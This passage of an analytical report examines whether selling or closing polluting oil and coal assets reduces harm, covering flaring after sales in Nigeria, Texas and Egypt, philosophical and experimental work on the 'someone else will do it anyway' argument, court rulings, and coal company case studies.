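| Oasis to Percussion, Texas | Flaring intensity roughly unchanged | Flaring fell across the basin, but not at similar producers |
| Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni to Trans-Niger, Nigeria | Flaring more than quadrupled | No comparison group, and the buyer planned to raise output |
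| BP to Dragon Oil, Egypt | Flaring more than quadrupled | The full report does not include the case |

None of the four assets improved, but the way they were chosen made improvement less likely to appear. Malek and colleagues picked them from deals they had already labelled as risky, then narrowed the list by data quality. They chose Texas because ESG Dynamics specialises in it, and Africa and the Middle East because fewer clouds block the satellites there. They say the cases are not representative. The cases show that flaring can rise sharply after a sale, but not how often this happens or whether the average sale does any harm.

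The companies disputed some of the conclusions, according to *Oil giants sell dirty wells to buyers with looser climate goals* (2022), a New York Times report republished by The Financial Express. Slant said the numbers did not appear to be accurate but gave no details. Apache objected to the assumption that a buyer would plug wells on Apache's schedule.

### How much flaring rose at Umuechem

Published figures for the rise in flaring at Umuechem range from fourfold to ninefold. The differences come largely from the choice of baseline.

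Malek and colleagues do not say in the text of the full report how many times flaring increased. They give only 4.1 million cubic feet a week after the sale and "almost no routine flaring" before it. The "more than quadrupling" in EDF's summary refers to average weekly flaring and implies an average of just under 1 million cubic feet a week before the sale. Nexus Media News used the weekly maximum instead, which was 2 million cubic feet before the sale. Press figures of over 700% and ninefold would require an average of about half a million cubic feet a week before the sale, which neither the full report nor the summary gives.

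The average of almost 1 million cubic feet probably comes from gas flared during breakdowns and for safety. This does not count as routine, so the average can be consistent with "almost no routine flaring". The 4.1 million cubic feet a week is a better number to use than a multiple, because the baseline is so low that a small change in it can turn a fourfold rise into a ninefold one.

Later data suggest that the increase continued after the handover. Climate Home News commissioned an analysis of satellite data for Oyigbo, a field that Shell sold in early 2021 for $533 million, the same price as in the deal that included Umuechem. Fifteen times as much gas burned there in 2024 as in 2020. Even if production there doubled, as the operator says it did across the block, flaring per barrel rose more than sevenfold. However, the comparison uses only one year from before the sale, and 2020 was unusual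 for oil producers.

The national trend explains little of this. *NNPC, Oando join global push to end gas flaring* (Simon, 2026) reported that flaring in Nigeria rose in 2025 for the third year in a row. It rose 8% that year, according to World Bank figures in *Nigerian Oil Firms Back 2030 Flaring Pledge* (The Rio Times, 2026).

A larger sale allows a somewhat better test. In 2025 Shell sold its remaining onshore Nigerian business to Renaissance, a group of mostly local companies. Satellites detected flaring at 13 of the blocks. Between the year before the sale and the year after, average daily flaring rose at ten of them, fell at two and did not change at one. Hallmark News reports increases of 93% at one block, 390% at another and more than twentyfold at a third.

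Unlike EDF's cases, these blocks include some that improved. If rises and falls were equally likely and the blocks were independent, ten or more rises out of twelve changes would happen only about 2% of the time. But the blocks share an owner, and probably pipelines and security problems too, so they provide much less evidence than twelve separate sales would. The multiples also don't show how much gas was involved, and a twentyfold rise at a block that had barely flared can matter less than a 93% rise at a large one.

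Anchorage Daily News' *Big Oil is selling off its polluting assets with unintended consequences* (2023) also reports that flaring rose dramatically after several sales to Nigerian companies. The article relied partly on Capterio, which supplied EDF's figures for Umuechem, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

### When the seller was not the cleaner party

Malek and colleagues point out that some companies specialise in assets at a particular stage of life. An old field may be a minor concern for a global oil company but the main business of a small one, which then has more reason to repair leaks and sell gas instead of burning it. Capterio's chief executive, Mark Davis, told Energy Voice that "some buyers are as good or better", but he worried about the loss of disclosure. Duchin and colleagues initially expected sales to move plants to owners who were better at treating pollution.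 They did not find this on average, though some individual buyers may still have improved matters.

Sellers can also have poor records. Wood Mackenzie's *Shell to divest its entire Nigeria joint venture portfolio* ranks emissions from Shell's onshore and shallow-water assets in the Niger Delta among the highest in the company's portfolio. The energy consultancy attributes them to ageing infrastructure, under-investment, vandalism and continued flaring. About half of Shell's worldwide flaring in 2023 came from its Nigerian facilities, according to company figures in TopNaija's *Shell Nigeria's flaring activity raises concerns*. If a seller has let its equipment deteriorate, flaring might have risen even without a sale, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to the buyer.

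The Gulf of Suez raises the same problem. BP (2019) announced that its sale to Dragon Oil included its interest in the Gulf of Suez Petroleum Company (Gupco), which runs the oil terminal at Ras Shukeir. The Egyptian government owns half of Gupco, so one shareholder changed but the operating company stayed the same. SourceMaterial's *BP's latest dirty secret* found tender documents from 2019, the year BP agreed to sell, for a plant to treat the terminal's waste water. The water contained up to 384 times as much lead as Egyptian law allows. Flaring may well have increased under Dragon Oil, but the operation was not clean when BP handed it over.

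A buyer that runs an old asset more cheaply can also keep it open for longer. Production at the wells Apache sold had been falling for a year and a half, and it rose after Slant took over. Suppose the seller would have closed a field after five years, but the buyer runs it for ten at the same rate of production, with 20% less harm per barrel. The buyer then causes 60% more harm in total than the seller would have.

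### Signs that a sale will worsen conduct

Most of these signs come from individual cases, so they are reasons to investigate a buyer rather than proof that it will do worse.

- **The seller does better than the local authorities demand.** A buyer can then save money by lowering standards without much risk of a penalty. This may be why sales changed so little in the United States, where the same reporting duties and pollution rules apply to both owners, while flaring rose at many of the Nigerian fields. Premium Times found that one Nigerian operator had admitted breaking two major requirements on flaring and methane but faced no known sanction.
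- **The buyer plans to raise output quickly.** Trans-Niger wanted to triple production at the block containing Umuechem. Without new equipment to capture the gas, more oil usually means more flaring. A buyer with a funded plan for that equipment is less of a concern.
- **The buyer needs early income to repay its loans.** The financing for Trans-Niger's purchase included a $250 million loan secured on oil reserves, and Energy Voice lists Shell among the other lenders. SOMO's *Shell's reckless divestment from Niger Delta*, from a Dutch research group, argues that some buyers in the region seem set up to extract the remaining oil and then disappear. Such a buyer has little reason to pay for repairs that take years to recover their cost, or to plug old wells.
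- **A regulator has doubted the buyer's ability.** Nigeria's regulator blocked the Renaissance sale in October 2024 because the group had not shown that it could manage the assets, according to Enerdata's *Nigeria approves Shell's $2.4bn asset sales to local Renaissance Group*. The oil ministry later approved it. The important question in such a case is what the buyer changed between the two decisions.
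- **Public reporting will stop.** Less disclosure does not necessarily mean more pollution, but it makes a decline in standards harder to notice. The seller can collect several years of data before the sale and make continued reporting a condition of the contract.

A buyer's flaring record at the fields it already runs is a better guide to the harm it is likely to cause than whether it has signed a climate pledge. Nigeria's state oil company, NNPC, and the Nigerian producer Oando have both signed a charter to end routine flaring by 2030, but flaring in the country continues to rise. Satellite data often make it possible to check a buyer's record before the sale.

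## Testing the argument that someone else will do it anyway

In October 2016 some British members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, amid allegations that its forces had used British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would happily sell the weapons instead, with fewer scruples. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes his speech as an example of what economists call the *replacement logic*. Oil companies and AI developers also make this argument.

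Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The activity will continue without me.
2. My successor will be no better.
3. Only the difference I make counts.
4. So I may take part.

The first two premises are factual claims, one about the leakage rate and the other about the successor's harm per unit. Johnson claimed more than the second premise requires, since he expected Britain's successors to be worse. The third premise is moral, so evidence about markets cannot settle it. Most disputes about the argument go badly because one side attacks the first premise while the other defends the third.

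### The case for taking the job

The best-known examination of the argument is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). It starts with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover noticed that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, yet it is hard to say what is wrong with it if consequences decide whether an act is right.

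Two years earlier, Bernard Williams had described a harder case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. If he refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research forward with more zeal.

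Williams stipulates that both factual premises are true in this case. If the rival would advance the weapons 1.5 times as fast, George's refusal increases the harm by half and leaves his family poor. The case for accepting is therefore stronger than "it makes no difference", and a *consequentialist*, someone who judges acts only by their results, should tell him to take the job.

### Replies that reject the third premise

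Williams thought this verdict overlooked how a person's actions come from his deepest commitments. Consequentialism, he argued, requires George to set those commitments aside whenever other people's choices change which action has the best outcome. Williams considered this an attack on George's *integrity*, meaning the connection between what he believes in and what he does. He also rejected the idea that George is as responsible for what the rival does after George refuses as he is for his own actions.

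Glover replied to this with Williams's other example, in which a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one of them, the others will go free. If he refuses, he avoids killing anyone himself, but nineteen people die who could have been saved. Glover also denied that overriding a strong moral feeling means losing one's integrity. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday, and he is right to ignore it.

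I think the reply works better for Jim than for George, whose refusal has a much less certain cost.

Williams was also writing about an individual person. A company doesn't have a single set of commitments that lasts through a lifetime, so his objection applies more strongly to the employee who has to do the work than to the board that decides whether to stay in the business.

A second reply is based on complicity. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if it would have happened without them. His main example is the bombing of Dresden, where no single crew changed the outcome. Glover answers by judging people separately from their acts, so that we can admire someone who refuses and still think that refusing was the wrong decision.

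That answer is less convincing when the wrong is grave and direct. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has pointed out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. Leakage is 100% and the successor is exactly as bad, but hardly anyone would accept the excuse. The third premise is easier to believe for a barrel of oil or a pack of cigarettes, where the harm is diffuse and the product has legitimate buyers.

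Derek Parfit tried to answer the argument while still judging acts by their consequences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

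This fits a firing squad better than George's laboratory, because both gunmen act, while George's rival is only waiting. Parfit picked out the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, and in George's case that group must include the rival. A consequentialist can agree that the two chemists together ought to refuse and still point out that the rival won't.

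Parfit himself accepted replacement reasoning in some cases. He imagined four people who can save a hundred trapped miners, with a fifth ready to step in. If one of the four could save ten other people elsewhere, he should go, because the fifth will take his place.

### What the third premise leaves out

Glover's own main response is that even if only the difference a person's choice makes counts, that difference may not be zero. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for useful work, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may make the field slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him. If he takes the job and then campaigns against such research, people will think him a hypocrite.

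He might take the job and work slowly. That would reduce the harm, but he would have to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubted that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. A company that stays in a business "to improve it from within" faces a milder version of this problem, since its staff are usually paid to make the business grow.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover called them *spirals* and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each sale weakens confidence and prompts more people to sell. One firm's exit may likewise make lenders and recruits a little more wary of the firms that remain. Spirals are easy to overstate because it is hard to predict when one will start or how fast it will go. Glover also conceded that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects,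 whose position is very close to George's, might have good reason to take the job.

The related excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter is weaker. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of the 100 villagers, which adds up to one lunch.

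Production often changes in large steps, so a small change in demand may have no effect unless it triggers one of those steps. Kagan (2011) uses expected value to address cases in which many people together cause a bad result although no single act seems to matter. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most customers change nothing by not buying one, but about one in 25 prevents the order of a whole crate. The average effect is still one chicken per customer. Similar reasoning applies to a firm's exit if it has a small chance of closing a mine.

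### Whether workers and firms are really replaceable

80,000 Hours once gave the first premise a prominent place in its advice. It reasoned that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations does not save 100 lives, because another surgeon would have done many of them. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity still defended the comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of it and for using it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

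The main problem with the argument is that replacement reduces a worker's effect by an unknown amount, and even half of a large harm is large. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who got the job was probably the best candidate, so the next one would do it less well. In a harmful job, a good recruit may therefore do more damage than the replacement would have done. Similarly, a company that is unusually good at finding oil cannot assume that its successor would find as much.

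The software engineer Ben Kuhn disputes the premise more directly in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. He points out that some firms hire everyone who meets their standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts, so one person's refusal leaves the firm one worker short. Supply and demand predicts partial replacement where firms do respond to the supply of workers. Kuhn also argues that outsiders know too little about hiring to work out what would have happened.

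Commenters on Kuhn's essay accepted much of this but not all. One replied that firms across a sector raise their hiring standards when good applicants are plentiful and lower them when they are scarce, so the result is closer to partial replacement than to none. The same commenter argued that someone who doesn't know how much replacement would occur should fall back on the standard economic estimate rather than assume that nobody would step in. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that one extra applicant adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job, which corresponds to a leakage rate of 20–80%, similar to the range that the elasticity formula gives for products.

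### When every firm can say the same

Suppose five firms each make 20 units of a harmful product, and each could expand to supply the whole market. If one leaves, the other four make up the difference and output stays at 100. Each firm can truthfully say that its own exit would not reduce output. But if all five left, output would fall to zero. Each firm's claim is true only because the others are willing to continue, and they continue because each believes the same about its own exit.

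Glover did not think it helped to give the common reply, "What if everyone acted that way?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a fair version of the question has to describe the whole situation. For the scientist, the question becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Versions that ignore what others will do can lead to disastrous choices. For example, a country might disarm because every country should, and find that it is the only one to do so.

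Firms that stay in a profitable business after others have given it up may also be accused of unfairness, because they can pick up the customers of those that left. Glover accepted that it is unfair to stop pushing a car that others are pushing uphill, because they have to push harder, but saw nothing unfair in skipping a vote that would not have mattered. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, replies that not doing one's part may be unfair even when it leaves nobody else worse off.

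The more practical response is to change the situation that makes all five statements true. A firm can offer to leave if its competitors do, although competition law may limit such agreements. It can also support a ban or a standard that applies to everyone. Whether it does so is a good test of its sincerity. A firm that stays only because its rivals would fill the gap has no reason to oppose a rule that would stop them, so if it lobbies against the rule, it probably has some other reason for staying.

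### Experiments on the excuse

Falk and colleagues tested whether people behave worse when they think their choice won't matter. In Bonn, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died, and those who had refused still got nothing.

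Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% chose the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, where every mouse died. The difference in choices is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a children's cancer charity. When people chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

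The death of every mouse is only weak evidence that being in a group changed how people behaved. If group members had refused as often as people deciding alone, 54% of the time, the chance that all eight would refuse was 0.54 to the eighth power, or 0.7%. Nearly all the mice would have died anyway, because the rule let the least scrupulous member decide for the group. Similarly, in a market where any one supplier can serve every customer, the least scrupulous supplier decides whether the activity continues.

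Group members who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues interpret this as the belief driving the choice, but they asked about beliefs just after people had chosen, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Their model also describes how the excuse can spread. A few people would take the money in any case. Their presence makes everyone else's refusal less likely to matter, so the next most willing people take it too, and so on. The model puts the average moral cost of killing eight mice at about €71 per person, far more than the €10 that anyone gained. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, as participants learned afterwards.)

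Findings from other experiments differ on when the excuse works. A seminar abstract by Bartling (2015), *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, reported that people ignored the possibility of replacement when a clear social norm condemned the act. The published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), more cautiously describes the results of a series of experiments as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

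Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), found that a norm against harmful trades can exist without preventing them. Five buyers and five sellers traded with each other, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade one unit per round, and in another three. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market, so no individual refusal could stop a trade. In that third market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, compared with 16% and 32% in the other two.

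Participants disapproved of the trades about equally in all three markets, even though more of them traded in some markets than in others. The result also held when Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling moral preferences, so a few ruthless traders cannot explain it. When the researchers led traders to expect more activity from others, those traders became more active themselves. This is better evidence that expectations affect behaviour than asking people about their beliefs.

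Merely suggesting that someone else will do it anyway may be enough to change people's choices. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a cheap flight and a more expensive train journey, among other products. Some choices had real consequences, paying either cash to the participant or a donation that cut carbon emissions. Telling people that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people told nothing. A similar line about imported apples had no significant effect. These results are preliminary and the effects are modest, but participants saw no evidence that another passenger would take the seat.

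### Courts disagree about substitution

Courts usually hear this argument in cases about opening or expanding a mine. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a US federal appeals court considered four coal leases in Wyoming covering about two billion tons. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had assumed that refusing the leases would not affect emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. The court called this assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. It told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

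In *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019), a court in New South Wales refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine. The company had argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy coal from other mines, but Judge Brian Preston found no proof of this. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some other, hypothetical project might cause it too. The first point counts against premise 1 and the second against premise 3. He also objected to the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community, so the ruling did not depend on climate alone. The company did not appeal.

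In neighbouring Queensland, by contrast, the Court of Appeal in 2016 upheld a decision on the Alpha coal mine that relied on a finding that other coal would fully replace the mine's output. By 2022 the state's Land Court had rejected a similar argument for another mine.

The best-known ruling in a company's favour concerns fuel sales. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but could not determine a specific percentage for its customers' emissions. It also doubted that the order would work, because Shell could comply by giving up its large trade in fuel produced by other companies, and other dealers would sell the same fuel to the same customers. Milieudefensie, the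 environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to. A competitor can easily replace a fuel dealer, because reselling fuel takes little more than storage and contracts, whereas replacing a mine takes years and a suitable deposit. The Hague court drew this distinction and said that oil companies' investments in new fields might conflict with their duty. The burden of proof also differed. In Wyoming and New South Wales, those who wanted the mine needed the substitution claim to be true. In The Hague, Milieudefensie had to show that its proposed order would reduce emissions.

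The American ruling may now be harder to repeat. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream.

### Britain leaves the slave trade

The argument was familiar in 1788, when William Cowper mocked it in his poem *Pity for Poor Africans*. The speaker deplores slavery but reasons that if Britain stops buying slaves, the French, Dutch and Danes will buy them instead. Cowper compares him to a schoolboy who "shared in the plunder, but pitied the man." The boy objects to robbing a poor man's orchard, then joins in because the other boys will take the apples anyway.

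In the House of Commons debate of April 1792, opponents of abolition again predicted that other countries would take over the slave trade. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied that other countries could cite Britain as their own reason to continue, and that the trade would never end if every nation waited for the others. The Commons voted 230 to 85 for abolition, but only after adding the word "gradually", and the House of Lords stalled the measure. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

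The table shows, in thousands, how many people each nation's ships took from Africa. The estimates come from SlaveVoyages, a database that historians compiled from shipping records.

| Carrier | 1776–1800 | 1826–1850 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 749 | 0 |
| France | 433 | 68 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,300 |
| Spain | 6 | 401 |
| Others | 147 | 2 |
| Total | 2,009 | 1,771 |

Britain had carried more than a third of the captives, yet a generation after it left, the total had fallen by only 12%. This seems largely to support the opponents of abolition, but much of the growth in other countries' trade was not leakage. Planters in Brazil and Cuba wanted more slaves to grow coffee and sugar, and Portuguese and Brazilian ships had supplied Brazil long before 1807. The revolution in Haiti had also destroyed France's largest market. It is impossible to tell from the totals how large the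 trade would have been if Britain had stayed.

Some leakage is still likely. Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson (1995) found that slave prices on parts of the West African coast fell after British buyers left, which would have made the trade cheaper for those who remained. But the 1807 law also closed Britain's colonies to new captives from Africa, so foreign ships could not simply take over the customers there, as a rival can when a company leaves a market.

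Britain then worked to keep its opponents' prediction from coming true. It paid and pressed other governments to sign treaties against the slave trade, and its navy freed roughly 150,000 people from slave ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil ended its trade soon afterwards. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) put the cost of the whole campaign at nearly 2% of Britain's national income a year for sixty years. Britain could hardly have demanded such treaties while its own merchants were still in the business. A company can't use force as Britain did, but it can use its money and influence to push for a change in the law, and it will be more believable once it has left the business.

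### Questions to ask of anyone who uses the argument

Sometimes the argument is sound, as it may be for George. These questions help to tell such cases from excuses.

- **Who exactly would take over, and how soon?** A firm should be able to name likely successors and show that they have the capacity, the licences and the customers. "The market" is not an answer. If the evidence supports only 60% replacement, the firm has to defend the other 40% of the harm on some other ground.
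- **How does the firm know that the successor would be worse?** It should compare measured harm per unit, not reputations or pledges.
- **What is the firm doing with its place?** The case for George depends on his being less zealous than his rival. A careful firm that expands as fast as a careless one loses much of its reason to stay.
- **Does it support rules that would bind everyone?** Its lobbying record is better evidence than its speeches.
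- **What would change its mind?** If the firm cannot describe a fall in leakage, or an improvement in its rivals, that would lead it to leave, the argument is probably not the real reason it stays.
- **Who checked the reasoning?** The people who profit from staying are badly placed to judge whether their exit would matter. Someone with no stake in the answer should review the estimate before the firm relies on it.
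- **Is there anything the firm would refuse to do even if a successor were certain?** Nearly everyone draws such a line somewhere, as with the hitman. The firm then has to explain why this activity falls on the permitted side, and pointing to the successor cannot do that.

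## Choosing between staying, running down, closing and selling

A company might own a coal mine that produces 10 million tonnes a year and has 20 years of coal left. If the company wants to do less harm, it can keep running the mine, wind it down by a set date, close it now or pass it to another owner.

| Option | Output over 20 years | Care | Clean-up money | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
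| Stay | 200 million tonnes | The current owner's | The current owner's assets | Full control |
| Run down evenly over ten years | 50 million tonnes | The current owner's, though maintenance may suffer near the end | The current owner's assets, with a known due date | Full control until closure |
| Close now | None | Matters only for the clean-up | The owner must pay at once | None over the mines that fill the gap |
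| Sell | 200 million tonnes, or more if the buyer extends the mine | The buyer's | The buyer's assets, plus anything the seller leaves | Only what the contract allows |

Other mines will replace part of any cut. At the 60% leakage rate used earlier, closing now reduces world output by 80 million tonnes and running down reduces it by 60 million. Running down therefore achieves three quarters of the reduction, and it gives workers and the local community time to prepare. However, a closure date ten years away is easy to postpone.

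Immediate closure avoids that risk, but the clean-up bill makes it expensive. At a discount rate of 7%, putting off a $1 billion bill for ten years cuts its present cost to about $510 million, so an owner may keep a mine open even if it barely covers its running costs.

A sale frees money and management time, and a specialist may run the mine better, although evidence from US plant sales shows no such improvement on average. If the buyer keeps the mine open for five more years, it produces an extra 50 million tonnes and, at the same leakage rate, world output rises by about 20 million tonnes.

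The case for staying is that it keeps a careful, well-funded owner responsible. In coal mining, such an owner can reduce methane leaks, dust, accidents and damage to the land, but most of the climate damage comes from burning the coal, and that is the same whoever mines it. Staying reduces that damage only if the owner mines less than a successor would.

### What three coal companies did

**Anglo American** split off its South African mines for thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, in June 2021. They became a separate listed company called Thungela, whose shares went to Anglo American's existing shareholders, an arrangement called a *demerger*. Anglo American (2021) described Thungela as a "responsible steward", gave it 2.5 billion rand (about $170 million) and agreed to keep marketing its coal for three years. In the same announcement, it advertised Thungela's "strong suite of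 life extension and replacement options".

Thungela has since extended its mines. Mining Weekly's *Thungela maintains production guidance on anticipated stronger second half performance* (2026) reports that the company has completed two South African projects, Annea and Zibulo North Shaft, and that a recent strategy review kept it focused on growth. MarketBeat reports that Thungela's export output was 16.5 million tonnes in 2020 and 17.8 million in 2025, but the later figure includes Ensham, an Australian mine that was not part of the demerger.

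Thungela expects to produce 13 to 13.6 million tonnes of coal in South Africa in 2026, about a fifth less than in 2020. Output fell because two older mines were due to finish in 2025 and poor rail service had held back exports for years, not because the company chose restraint. Mining Indaba's *Thungela strengthens coal platform as rail recovery and asset extensions support growth* reports that better rail access now lets the company raise output at the two new projects.

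Anglo American might have extended the mines itself, so it is unclear how much of this coal the demerger added. Thungela is not short of money. It reported net cash of 6.1 billion rand at the end of June 2026 in its half-year results. But it has started selling assets too, including the mining right at Kleinkopje, according to Quartr's *Thungela Resources (TGA) H1 2026 TU earnings summary*. Anglo American's assurances about Thungela do not cover later owners.

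In August 2020 BHP gave itself two years to dispose of three coal businesses, according to Argus Media's *BHP rethinks Australia coal plans on strong prices*. It sold its stake in the Cerrejón mine in Colombia to Glencore and its share of an Australian steelmaking-coal venture to Stanmore. Nobody bought Mt Arthur, a mine in New South Wales that produced about 20 million tonnes a year. Coal prices were at a record high, but the mine was technically complex and had a large clean-up bill, according to Republic of Mining's *Mining company fails to find buyer for Mt Arthur mine* (2022). BHP (2022) then told its workforce that it would keep the mine and stop mining by the end of June 2030.

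The 2030 closure date is 15 years earlier than BHP originally planned, but four years later than its existing permission to mine allowed. The state government has since approved the extra four years, according to *BHP wins approval to run Mt Arthur to 2030, eyes hydro future*. At 20 million tonnes a year, closing in 2030 instead of 2045 leaves up to 300 million tonnes in the ground. Compared with closing in 2026, it allows up to 80 million more to be mined. The first comparison favours BHP, because a mine that no one would buy might not have lasted until 2045 anyway. Still, some activists had wanted a managed closure rather than a sale, and they got it because the sale failed.

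Glencore, the world's largest listed coal producer, planned to demerge its coal business after buying 77% of Elk Valley Resources, which mines steelmaking coal, but decided to keep the business. In 2024 it consulted the holders of about two-thirds of its voting shares, and more than 95% of those who expressed a preference wanted to keep the coal, mainly for the cash it generates, according to Glencore's *Retention of the coal and carbon steel materials business* (2024). The Assay's *Glencore Keeps the Coal* reports that the company intends to run down its thermal coal mines by the mid-2040s.

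Glencore's thermal coal output has fallen slowly so far, from 99.6 million tonnes in 2024 to 98 million in 2025, according to Miningmx's *Glencore’s copper production falls 11% in 2025*. In the first half of 2026 it was 47.4 million tonnes, 1.9% less than a year earlier. At that pace, output would take about 36 years to halve. Mines close one at a time, so the decline could speed up later. But Sxcoal's *Glencore H1 coal output falls 4.8% YoY* attributes the latest fall to cuts at Cerrejón in response to market conditions, and Glencore could reverse those cuts if prices recover.

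### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

An owner who closes a mine still loses part of the benefit to leakage. In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, Harstad (2012) considers a coalition of countries that cares about climate damage while other countries do not. Whether the coalition burns less coal or mines less, leakage through the world price undoes part of the cut. To avoid this, Harstad proposes that the coalition buy the foreign deposits that would otherwise replace its own and leave them untouched.

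Suppose coal sells for $90 a tonne, and the price would rise to $100 once the coalition cuts its own mining. Each tonne does $40 of damage to the coalition. A foreign deposit that costs $95 a tonne to mine would earn its owner $5 a tonne at the new price, so any payment between $5 and $40 a tonne to keep the coal in the ground would make both sides better off. A deposit that costs $30 a tonne to mine would earn $70, which is more than the coalition would pay.

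The coalition therefore buys the deposits that cost between $60 and $100 to mine. These *marginal* deposits are the least profitable and the cheapest to give up. Some of them would stay closed at a price of $90 but open at $100. When the coalition then cuts its own output and the price rises, no foreign mine opens in response, because the coalition owns all the deposits that would have opened. It also doesn't need to restrict its own use of coal, so it does not make fuel cheaper for everyone else.

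In Harstad's model this produces the best possible outcome for the world, even though many countries never join. It needs demanding conditions, most of which he lists himself:

- The coalition must buy all the marginal deposits, and negotiations must not break down.
- A host country must not take back a deposit after selling it. Leasing may be safer where this is a risk.
- Owners must not respond by searching for new deposits to sell, or by investing in cheaper extraction.
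- Countries must be willing to join and pay. In one version of the model, where the coalition makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to identical countries, only two join.

A single company that shelves one mine does not meet the first condition, because other marginal mines remain available. The ordinary leakage formula therefore still applies. Leakage may be especially high now because some producers could easily expand. In Indonesia, for example, the International Energy Agency reports that low prices and weak demand cut output by more than 5.5% from its 2024 record.

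Harstad's reasoning is still useful for choosing which mine to close. Resources Review called Mt Arthur "effectively worthless", so BHP would lose little profit by leaving the coal it would have mined later in the ground. If two mines do the same damage per tonne and leakage is similar, closing one like Mt Arthur early avoids more harm per dollar of lost profit than closing a very profitable one.

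### When voting works better than selling shares

Shareholders in a polluting company face a similar choice between selling their shares and keeping them to vote for change. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each company can pay a cost c to avoid damage D to the rest of the world. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society if D is greater than c.

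Some investors are *socially responsible*, which here means that they give other people's welfare a weight w between 0 and 1, relative to their own. An investor who owns a share s of the company pays s × c if it cleans up, and the other shareholders pay the rest. The investor votes for the clean-up if:

w × (D − (1 − s) × c) > s × c

For an investor with a tiny shareholding, s is almost zero. Their own loss then hardly matters, so any weight above zero is enough for them to vote for a clean-up that benefits society. If most shareholders have such small holdings, the vote gives the right result.

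Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste called PFOA instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million and avoided $350 million of damage, but DuPont chose to pollute. An investor with $500,000 spread across the US stock market would have lost about 19 cents from incineration. The Bronfman family, which held about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million, so it would have voted to pollute if its w was below about 1%. (The calculation is hypothetical. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

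Selling shares works less well because investors who care only about profit buy them. If 10% of investors refuse to hold polluting companies, share values fall by only a tenth of the clean-up cost, and fewer than 10% of companies clean up. Investors who foresee this may not bother to sell. If every company faced DuPont's costs, nobody would sell unless some investors had a w of at least about 4%. Selling can even do harm by pushing companies into clean-ups that cost more than the damage they prevent.

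The case for voting depends on several assumptions:

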